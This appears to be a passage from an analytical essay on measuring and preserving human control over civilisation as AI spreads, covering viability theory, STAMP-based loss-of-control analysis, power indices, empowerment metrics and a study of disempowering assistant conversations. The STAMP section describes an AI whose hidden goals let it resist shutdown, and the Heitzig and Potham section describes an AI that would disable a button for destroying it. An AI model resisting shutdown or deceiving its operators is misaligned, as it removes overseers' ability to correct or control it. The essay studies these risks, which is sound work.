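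On variety, they argue that civilisation has survived shocks because its many peoples and institutions fail for unrelated reasons, which would no longer be true if most of them relied on the same few AI models. One remedy is to regulate AI companies as the world's most important banks are regulated. Regulators sort these banks into five tiers, set stricter capital requirements for each higher tier, and keep the top tier empty to discourage banks from growing into it. Governments could impose heavier duties on AI companies as more of society comes to depend on them.

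Alignment is harder to judge for humanity, because its goals emerge from what billions of people say to one another. Recommendation algorithms now influence which ideas people see. In a 2023 experiment with about 5,000 users of X, switching on the algorithmic feed moved users' political attitudes towards conservative positions, and the change persisted after they went back to a chronological feed. This is good evidence that a feed can shift opinions, but the experiment covered only one platform, and other influences might cancel the effect across a whole society.

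### Predictions or a vocabulary?

The payments company Klarna offers a possible test of Ashby's law. It replaced much of its customer service with an AI assistant, which handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month. The assistant resolved routine queries in under two minutes, while human staff took eleven. But service in unusual cases became much worse, and the company decided to rehire people. We would expect this if the assistant had fewer distinct responses than the staff, because routine queries need only a few. More generally, when AI replaces people, average performance may improve while rare cases go badly.

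However, Chin and colleagues applied the law to Klarna after the event. To make a prediction, someone would have to list the likely disturbances beforehand and check which ones the new system could not handle. A customer service department could do this fairly easily, but a civilisation could not, because nobody knows every disturbance it will face. After any disaster, we could say that the civilisation had lacked the necessary variety.

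The four conditions also overlap, as Chin and colleagues acknowledge. If a government clings to an outdated goal, they could call this a failure to reset goals, a bad decision within the control loop or a misaligned subsystem. Almost any failure fits at least one heading, and none of the headings includes a rate at which control declines. For humanity, the conditions are therefore mainly a vocabulary and a useful checklist.

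One of their claims at least predicts a direction. More alignment tends to mean less effective variety, because rules that keep subordinates aligned usually restrict what they can do. A company that allows its AI agents to take only approved actions will be safer from those agents but less able to cope with unforeseen events.

An economist would object that the disturbances in Ashby's table do not react to the country's choices. If all four disturbances are equally likely, a country that can only import grain copes half the time. But an enemy who knew this would always choose a blockade. Chin and colleagues leave such games to future research, which could use game theory.

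The table also doesn't show why a response may be missing. Suppose a grain reserve costs 2 a year, and a worldwide crop failure, which has a 1% chance of happening each year, would cost the country 1,000 but the grain merchants only 50. The reserve would save the country 10 a year on average, but it would save the merchants only 0.5, which is less than it costs, so they will not keep one. We can use Ashby's law to identify the missing response and economics to explain why nobody pays for it.

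### The point of no return

Ashby's law does not show how long a regulator has left to act. The French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed viability theory to study whether a system can stay within acceptable limits over time. Suppose that its state x changes according to

dx/dt = f(x, u),

where u is the policy people choose from those available to them. If K is the set of acceptable states, its viability kernel is

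Viab(K) = {x_0 in K : some policy keeps x(t) in K for all t ≥ 0}.

The viability kernel contains every starting state from which some policy can keep the system within the limits forever. A system outside the kernel will eventually break the limits whatever people do, even if it is still within them today.

For example, let h be the influence people have over their civilisation, from 0 for none to 1 for complete influence. Suppose it falls by 0.02 a year, and people can restore at most 0.05h a year, because people with less influence have less to fight back with. If they make every effort, then

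h_{t+1} = 1.05h_t − 0.02.

Decline and restoration balance when h is 0.4. Above that level, people can stop or reverse the decline, but below it no policy can. The viability kernel therefore contains only the levels from 0.4 to 1, even if people would accept any level of influence above 0.1.

A society that starts just outside the kernel, at 0.39, loses its influence very slowly at first.

| Years from the start | Influence, with every effort to restore it |
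|---|---|
| 0 | 0.390 |
| 20 | 0.373 |
| 40 | 0.330 |
| 60 | 0.213 |
| 70 | 0.096 |
| 76 | 0 |

After 40 years, people still have 85% of their initial influence, even though they were certain to lose it from the start. They lose only 0.0005 in the first year, while a society that starts at 0.41 gains 0.0005 and can keep its influence forever. Measured to two decimal places, h would show no change in either society for the first eight years.

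Delay can take a society out of the viability kernel without any sudden change. If people's influence starts at 0.9 and they do nothing, it falls to 0.4 after 25 years. They can still hold it there if they make every effort from then on. If they wait one more year, it falls to 0.38 and they can no longer save it, although it takes about another 62 years to disappear.

The threshold exists because people need influence to restore influence. If they could always restore 0.03 a year, they could recover from any level, even zero. If they could never restore more than 0.01, they would lose their influence even from a starting level of 1. Something between these extremes seems plausible, because people defend their influence by voting, striking and refusing orders, which all work less well as they lose it. But nobody has estimated these rates, and h is hard to measure.

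### Shelters and backwaters

*Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states* (Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues, 2016) uses similar ideas to classify possible states of the Earth system, which includes both nature and human society. It compares humanity to people in a boat, where the current is what happens by default and rowing is deliberate management. Conditions are acceptable in the sunlit parts of the river and unacceptable in the dark parts. The classification depends on which parts people can reach and whether they can stay there.

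| Region | What people can do |
|---|---|
| Shelter | Stay in the sun for ever without rowing |
| Glade | Row to a shelter without leaving the sun |
| Lake | Stay in the sun by continuing to row, or reach a shelter by passing through the dark |
| Backwater | Stay in the sun by continuing to row, but never reach a shelter |
| Eddy | Return to the sun again and again, but never stay there |
| Abyss | Delay ending up in the dark for good, but not prevent it |
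| Trench | Nothing that would get them out of the dark |

People can drift from the regions with access to a shelter into a backwater, then an eddy, an abyss and a trench, but no amount of management can take them back up this sequence. Heitzig and colleagues' example of a backwater is a "machine world" in which people control nature down to the smallest detail. They can live well there for ever, but only by managing it constantly, because they have changed the ecosystem irreversibly.

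In a lake, people must choose between comfort now and safety later. Heitzig and colleagues suggest that a rapid move to a carbon-free economy could involve this choice if it temporarily made poorer countries worse off. Comparing total benefits and costs could hide that only one of the options requires uninterrupted effort.

They also applied the classification to simple mathematical models. In one, carbon moves between the ocean, the land and the atmosphere, and people can halve the rate at which they remove it from the land. With the limits they chose, the model has both a shelter and a glade. If people required more carbon on land than would remain there without management, the shelter would disappear. Heitzig and colleagues chose these models for simplicity rather than realism, so the results do not show which region the real Earth is in. A 2017 follow-up, *From lakes and glades to viability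 algorithms*, redefined the main regions in terms of viability kernels so that a computer can calculate their shapes and sizes.

The example of human influence has no shelter, since influence always falls if people do nothing. Levels above 0.4 are a backwater, those between 0.1 and 0.4 are an abyss, and those below 0.1 are a trench. Kulveit and his co-authors argued that societies have served people largely because they could not run without them. If that is right, humanity may have spent its history in something like a shelter. AI could turn that shelter into a backwater, where people keep their influence only as long as they work to defend it.

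### Who does the rowing?

Unlike the single crew of Heitzig's boat, humanity consists of people who may each prefer to let others row. A society can be inside the viability kernel because some policy would work, even if nobody would choose that policy. Suppose people make only half the possible effort because everyone relies on everyone else. They then restore 0.025h a year, and the level needed to stop the decline rises from 0.4 to 0.8. A society at 0.6 could keep its influence if everyone cooperated, but at half effort its influence falls below 0.4 in about 28 years. After that, even full cooperation would not stop the decline.

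An economist would also ask why influence falls by 0.02 a year. The example assumes this rate, so it describes a decline without explaining it. A better model would derive the rate from the decisions of firms and governments that replace people with AI. Estimating the rate from past data would be open to the Lucas critique, since firms and voters might behave differently under a policy to protect human influence.

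The threshold is the yearly decline divided by the restoration rate, or 0.02/0.05 = 0.4, so uncertainty about either rate matters a great deal. If people could restore only 0.04h a year, the threshold would be 0.5, and a society at 0.45 could no longer stop its decline. A cautious society could aim for a level that is safe under every plausible combination of rates. If the decline might be as fast as 0.03 a year and restoration as slow as 0.04h, that level would be 0.75.

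Viability theory could help economists in return. The growth models didn't supply a value for life without control, so someone had to choose one, and the results depended heavily on that choice. Heitzig and colleagues point out that standard methods for finding the best policy usually require a numerical value for every state, whereas their classification requires only a line between acceptable and unacceptable states. People would still disagree about where to draw that line. In the example, however, any line above 0 and up to 0.4 gives the same kernel.

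### Accidents as failures of control

Safety engineers apply the idea of control more practically. STAMP, an approach developed by the American engineer Nancy Leveson, treats accidents as failures to keep a system within safe limits. Older methods focus mainly on broken parts, but an accident can happen even when every part works as intended.

Analysts apply STAMP through a procedure called STPA. They list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them, then draw a diagram of who controls what and what feedback they receive. For each action a controller can take, they consider four ways it could be unsafe:

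- The controller fails to take it when it is needed.
- The controller takes it when it is not needed.
- The controller takes it at the wrong time.
- The controller continues it for too long or stops too soon.

Finally, the analysts look for reasons each of these might happen. In the Hugging Face breach, for example, OpenAI failed to stop its tests in time because it did not know there was a reason to, so a test of the off switch would not have revealed the problem.

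*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method for AI. It includes a table of possible causes of loss of control, intended as prompts for people responsible for the safety of AI systems. In one entry, an operator with a kill switch wrongly assumes that an AI system has the goals its designers intended. The system obeys instructions only when they do not interfere with its actual goals, so the operator may be unable to shut it down or keep it shut down.

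Other causes lie outside the AI system. Regulators may write rules too slowly or too vaguely for an operator to use, and companies may fail to agree on which rules are needed. An operator may think more slowly than the AI system or know less than it, and so act too late. As a fuller example, Barrett and colleagues analysed a national intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. They examined faults in the controller, in the equipment that carries out its orders, in the process it controls and in the sensors that report back.

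The method's one encouraging precedent is that engineers have applied it to organisations in which one chief executive controls thousands of people who collectively know far more than the executive does. Barrett and colleagues accept that AI may be harder to control, because it could work faster and deceive people on a larger scale, and they leave open whether the method would work for AGI. If analysts could find no workable way to control a proposed system, that would itself be a reason not to build it.

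The study covers only human operators in charge of a process that contains AI. It leaves out interactions between AI agents, people who deliberately undermine controls, and systems with no single controller. Humanity has no single controller, so the study would need substantial extension before it could apply to control over civilisation. An analyst could start with smaller structures that do have controllers, such as a regulator overseeing a company that oversees its AI systems.

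### From one failure to a lasting loss

In October 2026, Sienicki and Sienicki extended the search for failures to civilisation as a whole. They divide each route to disaster into steps and ask which safeguards would have to fail at each one. Evidence for one step is not evidence for the next. Showing that AI could cause a financial collapse, for instance, does not show that civilisation could never recover, let alone that everyone would die. Unlike engineers who use standard failure-mode analysis, they do not score each possible failure for its severity, its likelihood and how hard it is to detect.

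They consider three permanent outcomes, which can overlap: extinction, the collapse of civilisation and human disempowerment. In slightly simplified notation, the probability of at least one of them is

P = p_cat(1 − Q_cat) + p_other,

where p_cat is the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe caused at least partly by AI, and Q_cat is the probability of avoiding all three outcomes if one happens. The last term, p_other, is the probability of reaching one of them without such a catastrophe, for example through gradual disempowerment. Suppose the three probabilities are 10%, 80% and 5%. The total is then 2% + 5% = 7%, and an analyst who considered only catastrophes would miss most of the risk.

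Sienicki and Sienicki also represent human agency by a number from 0 to 1, though they do not explain how to measure it. They insist that a low value does not prove permanent disempowerment, because people might still recover. To show that the loss is permanent, one must explain why recovery is impossible, and viability theory can provide that explanation. If we treat their number as h in the earlier example, people can recover from 0.41 but not from 0.39, because at 0.39 they no longer have enough influence to restore what they are losing.

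An economist's main objection to both kinds of hazard analysis would be that safeguards often fail because someone gains by weakening them. Suppose a disaster happens only when five independent safeguards all fail, and each has a 10% chance of failing. The chance of disaster is 1 in 100,000. If competition leads firms to spend so little on safeguards that each has a 50% chance of failing, the chance of disaster is 1 in 32. Barrett and colleagues mention competing interests and collective action problems as causes of missing rules, but they do not model how firms would respond to a new rule.

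The race models do this for spending on safety, but most of them reduce all safeguards to a single number. An economist could combine the two by giving each safeguard its own cost and its own effect on the risk. Firms choosing which safeguards to keep would be most likely to drop those that cost them a lot and mainly protected other people. Procedures for shutting down a system that many other organisations depend on might be among the first they dropped.

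## Measuring how much influence people have

The viability example put human influence on a scale from 0 to 1. Nobody knows how to measure that influence, but researchers have measured influence in narrower settings, including votes, share ownership and conversations with AI.

### Votes are not power

Suppose three shareholders have 50, 49 and 1 of a company's 100 votes, and a proposal needs 51 to pass. In 1965 the American lawyer John Banzhaf proposed measuring a voter's power by how often they are critical, meaning that a winning group would lose without them.

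| Winning group | Votes | Critical members |
|---|---|---|
| Largest and middle | 99 | Both |
| Largest and smallest | 51 | Both |
| All three | 100 | Largest only |

The largest shareholder is critical three times and the others once each, so the Banzhaf index gives them 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5 of the power. The shareholder with 49 votes has no more power than the one with a single vote.

A small change in shareholdings can also cause a large change in power. If the largest shareholder sold two votes to the smallest, any two of the three could win, and each would have a third of the power. If the largest shareholder instead bought the smallest's only vote, it would have all the power. A steady shift of shares from people to AI-run entities might go on for years without affecting who controls a company, and then suddenly change who does.

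The index always adds up to 1, so it cannot show that voters as a whole have lost power. If proposals needed all 100 votes, each shareholder would have an index of 1/3, but only a 25% chance of casting the deciding vote if the others voted yes or no at random. When proposals needed 51 votes, those chances were 75%, 25% and 25%. Neither measure accounts for who sets the agenda, so both would give no power to the chair who got her lorry depot, because she had no vote.

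### Who controls the world's companies

Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston (2011) tried to measure control worldwide in *The network of global corporate control*. They started with 43,060 multinational companies in a 2007 database and traced who owned them and what they owned. The resulting network had about 600,000 firms and shareholders, connected by a million ownership links.

They converted ownership into control with a simple rule that gives a majority shareholder full control and everyone else none. The total control of shareholder i is then

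c_i = Σ_j C_ij v_j + Σ_j C_ij c_j,

where v_j is the revenue of company j, and C_ij is 1 if i controls j and 0 if not. Suppose a fund owns 60% of a company that owns 60% of another, and each company has revenue of £100 million. The fund's ownership is worth 60 + 36 = £96 million of revenue, but it controls the full £200 million. Where companies own shares in one another, this formula can count the same revenue many times, so Vitali and colleagues developed a correction.

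"The Network of Global Corporate Control" found that 737 shareholders held 80% of the control over the revenue of multinational companies. The most powerful had about ten times as much control as their wealth would suggest. A core of 147 companies, three-quarters of them financial, held nearly 40% of all control and almost completely controlled one another. These results depend on how control is assigned. The majority rule gives control of a company to a shareholder with more than half the shares, so nobody would control a company whose three shareholders held 50%, 49% and 1%. However, the concentration was similar under two other rules.

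The main objection is that owning shares is not the same as controlling a company. Some theorists argue that financial institutions do not generally buy shares to exert control. Vitali and colleagues reply that there is also evidence of the opposite, and that the top shareholders are at least in a position to exert control by voting or negotiating in private. They acknowledge that no study had established whether the core ever acted as a bloc, so their figures are best read as estimates of potential control. The network data show who owns the shares but not who decides how to use them, so they would look the same if every fund let an AI system cast its votes.

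### Empowerment

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure that needs no votes or shares. They called it empowerment. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the idea, describes it as how much an agent influences its environment and how much of this influence it can perceive. The formula is

E = max I(A; S),

where A is the agent's action, S is what its senses later register, and I is the mutual information, the number of bits that one reveals about the other. The maximum is taken over every way of choosing actions, so empowerment measures what the agent could do rather than what it does.

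If each action always has the same result, empowerment is log2 of the number of results the agent can tell apart. Someone who can flip one of four switches, each for a different lamp, has 2 bits. If two of the switches are rewired to the same lamp, she has only three distinct results, or about 1.6 bits. If the lamps are in a room she cannot see into, she has 0 bits. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) notes that the exact value takes a lot of computation in more complicated cases, so researchers often have to approximate it.

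An entity can pass Chin and colleagues' test of control by giving up its more ambitious goals. Empowerment avoids this weakness because its formula does not include goals, so people cannot raise their score by wanting less. But this also means that empowerment counts trivial choices the same way as important ones. Being able to choose any of 1,024 colours for her passport gives a citizen 10 bits of empowerment, and being able to choose between war and peace gives her 1.

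Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, show that an AI assistant told to maximise empowerment may give someone wide influence over things that matter to none of their possible goals, even if another option would let them achieve every one. They also prove that being able to achieve many different goals guarantees a certain amount of empowerment, but that having empowerment does not guarantee any ability to achieve goals.

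They also consider how much an observer could learn about someone's goal by watching what happens. Suppose a lift always goes to the wrong floor, but in a consistent way. An observer who knew the pattern could work out where each passenger wanted to go, although none of them got there. Similarly, an AI company that could infer from people's behaviour exactly what they wanted would not necessarily give it to them.

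### Counting the goals people can reach

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes a measure based on how many different goals people could achieve. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) presents a revised version with four steps.

- C_h(g) is the probability that person h would achieve goal g if they tried, reduced for any delay.
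- I_h = log2 Σ_g C_h(g)^ζ is the power of person h, added up over all the goals they might have.
- P = −log2 Σ_h 2^(−ξ I_h) is the power of everyone at one time.
- L = −log2 E[(Σ_u γ^(u−t) 2^(−η P_u))^ρ] is long-term human power from time t onwards, where E is the average over possible futures and γ discounts later times.

The other Greek letters represent value judgements. A higher ζ gives more weight to goals that people can achieve reliably. Heitzig and Potham suggest setting it to 2. With that setting, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power, while someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four different possible outcomes, has log2(4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits. A higher ξ means more aversion to inequality between people, a higher η more aversion to inequality over time, and a higher ρ more aversion to uncertainty.

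The measure is meant as an objective for AI systems, which would act to increase L. A system would not need to know what people want, but it would need a model of how they would pursue each possible goal, including their mistakes. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a person wants a robot to do either A or B and gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. The robot can ask her to confirm her order. If her answers do not match, they start again. Each answer takes one step, and each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1%.

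| Times she must give the order | Her capability C for each goal | Her power I, with ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.891 | 0.67 bits |
| 2 | 0.964 | 0.89 bits |
| 3 | 0.958 | 0.88 bits |

The robot therefore asks for confirmation once. Asking again would prevent a few more mistakes, but she would lose more from the delay than she would gain. A robot that maximised empowerment would not ask at all, because that measure does not account for her mistakes.

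Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 version of the measure by training a robot in a small simulated world where a locked door blocked a person's way. The robot didn't know where the person wanted to go, but in all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move aside. The measure can therefore produce helpful behaviour in a very simple setting, but applying it to a whole society would require a far larger model of what people can do.

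### What the measure leaves out

Heitzig and Potham say they did not investigate people's ability to influence other people's power. This is a large omission for a measure of control over a civilisation, because much of the power of ministers, employers and generals consists of deciding what others can do.

They also warn that the list of possible goals can distort the results. Whoever writes the list can make almost any loss look small by adding trivial goals. Suppose a person can achieve every goal on a list of 100 different breakfasts and one political goal, replacing the government. If she loses the ability to replace the government, her power falls from log2(101) to log2(100), or by about 0.2%.

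The protection against inequality also depends on the size of the population. If ξ is 1 and two people each have 1 bit of power, no gain to one can make up for taking away the other's last choice. With three people, large enough gains to two of them can make up for the third's loss. In general, the protection holds exactly when the number of others who gain is at most 2^ξ − 1. To protect everyone's last choice against gains to 8 billion others, ξ would have to be about 33.

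Adding up individuals' capabilities also misses what people can do together. No single person could have saved the ozone layer, so each person's capability for that goal was close to zero, yet humanity achieved it. Heitzig and Potham mention in a footnote that one could measure the power of groups to achieve collective goals. This would be more relevant for a civilisation, but someone would first have to decide which collective goals to include.

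Maximising the measure could reduce people's control. In most of the cases Heitzig and Potham analyse, the AI system would let people pause it but would disable a button that destroyed it, because destroying it would permanently deprive them of its help. People could then score highly but be unable to get rid of the system. The score can also rise as people become more dependent on AI, since it counts what they can achieve with AI's help. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the system assume a small chance that it will break down or turn against people, which would give it a reason to keep people capable of managing without it.

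### A week of conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of disempowerment in how people already use AI. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic, and one of the others, Raymond Douglas, co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

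The study defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Transcripts rarely reveal a person's real values, so the study mainly measures the potential for each of these three problems. For example, an assistant that confirms a user's belief that the government is persecuting them creates severe potential for a distorted view of reality.

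Severe potential to distort a user's view of reality was rare, occurring in about 0.076% of conversations, or one in 1,300. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer still, though each occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. At the 0.076% rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 severe cases daily. Moderate or severe potential was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software development (below 1%).

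In some conversations, the harm seemed to have already happened. About 0.048% of conversations contained signs that a user had adopted a false belief and acted on it, and 0.018% contained signs that a user had done something that didn't fit their values. Some users had sent messages written by Claude to partners or relatives and then regretted it. The real rates may be higher, because people who regret taking advice often do not come back to tell the assistant.

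An AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the conversations on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. In a test, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a loose standard, since a rater that always answered "mild" would meet it for every conversation except those the human rated "severe".

Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in a different sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential increased, particularly from about June 2025. It also increased within the riskiest subjects, so a change in what people talked about cannot fully explain it. But the people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss their problems. The increase is therefore weak evidence that Claude was disempowering more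 of its users.

Users rated conversations with disempowerment potential more positively than average. This somewhat supports Oberman's assumption that people approve more of an adviser they rely on. However, users who had acted against their values gave below-average ratings, often because they regretted what they had done.

The study does not show whether society is losing control. It covers one company's product, looks at each conversation separately and does not compare users with people who took advice from other sources, such as friends. It also measures what happens to users, whereas control is an ability. Someone who lets Claude write a message she later regrets may still be able to write her own. A government could also hand all its decisions to AI while every citizen had healthy conversations with Claude. Sharma and colleagues note that gradual disempowerment could happen with or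 without the kind of disempowerment they measured.

### Indicators for a whole economy

If people have influence because others need their work, labour's share of income is the obvious statistic to watch. Most rich countries publish it, and it includes everyone's wages. But it can fall without people losing influence, for example if citizens own the computing power that replaces their work and still control how companies use it.

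The labour share can also stay high after people have lost their bargaining power. A government could pay its citizens generous salaries for jobs that nobody needed them to do. Even when the work is useful, the labour share may be a poor measure of how much output a strike would stop. If the US economy came to resemble Restrepo's model, the labour share might fall only from 60% to 50%, while the share of output lost in a general strike fell from nearly all to half. Economists could instead estimate how much output would fall if people stopped working for a month, though they would have to rely on models and data from small strikes.

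The share of public revenue that comes from wages is more directly related to political influence, because it indicates whether a government needs its citizens to earn money. But if governments tax AI profits lightly, this share can fall slowly even as workers' share of income drops quickly. Suppose wages are 60% of income and taxed at 30%, while profits are the other 40% and taxed at 5%. Wages then provide 90% of revenue. If wages' share of income halved to 30%, they would still provide 72% of revenue.

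This indicator can also fall when people have not lost control. For example, voters might exercise their control by replacing taxes on wages with taxes on land or pollution. The official tax categories are imprecise too. Income tax often covers dividends as well as wages, and sales taxes come partly out of wages even though governments record them separately.

A third possible indicator, the share of decisions made without human review, comes closest to measuring who decides. But a simple count could mislead, because a trading program may make millions of decisions a day and a cabinet only a few. Machines could make 99.9% of decisions in a society where people still made all the important ones. Weighting decisions by importance would help, but someone would have to choose the weights. A lack of review may also be harmless if people can easily inspect the results and take the decisions back.

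Human review may also give people little influence. An official who must approve 1,000 benefit decisions in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each. If she overturns only 1% of them, the system may be excellent, or she may have stopped reading. An office could find out by secretly planting wrong decisions among the real ones. Airports test security staff similarly by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans. If reviewers caught 90 of 100 planted errors one year and 40 a few years later, the office would know that they were losing real authority, even though they still reviewed every decision. The test would work only for errors that the people planting them could recognise.
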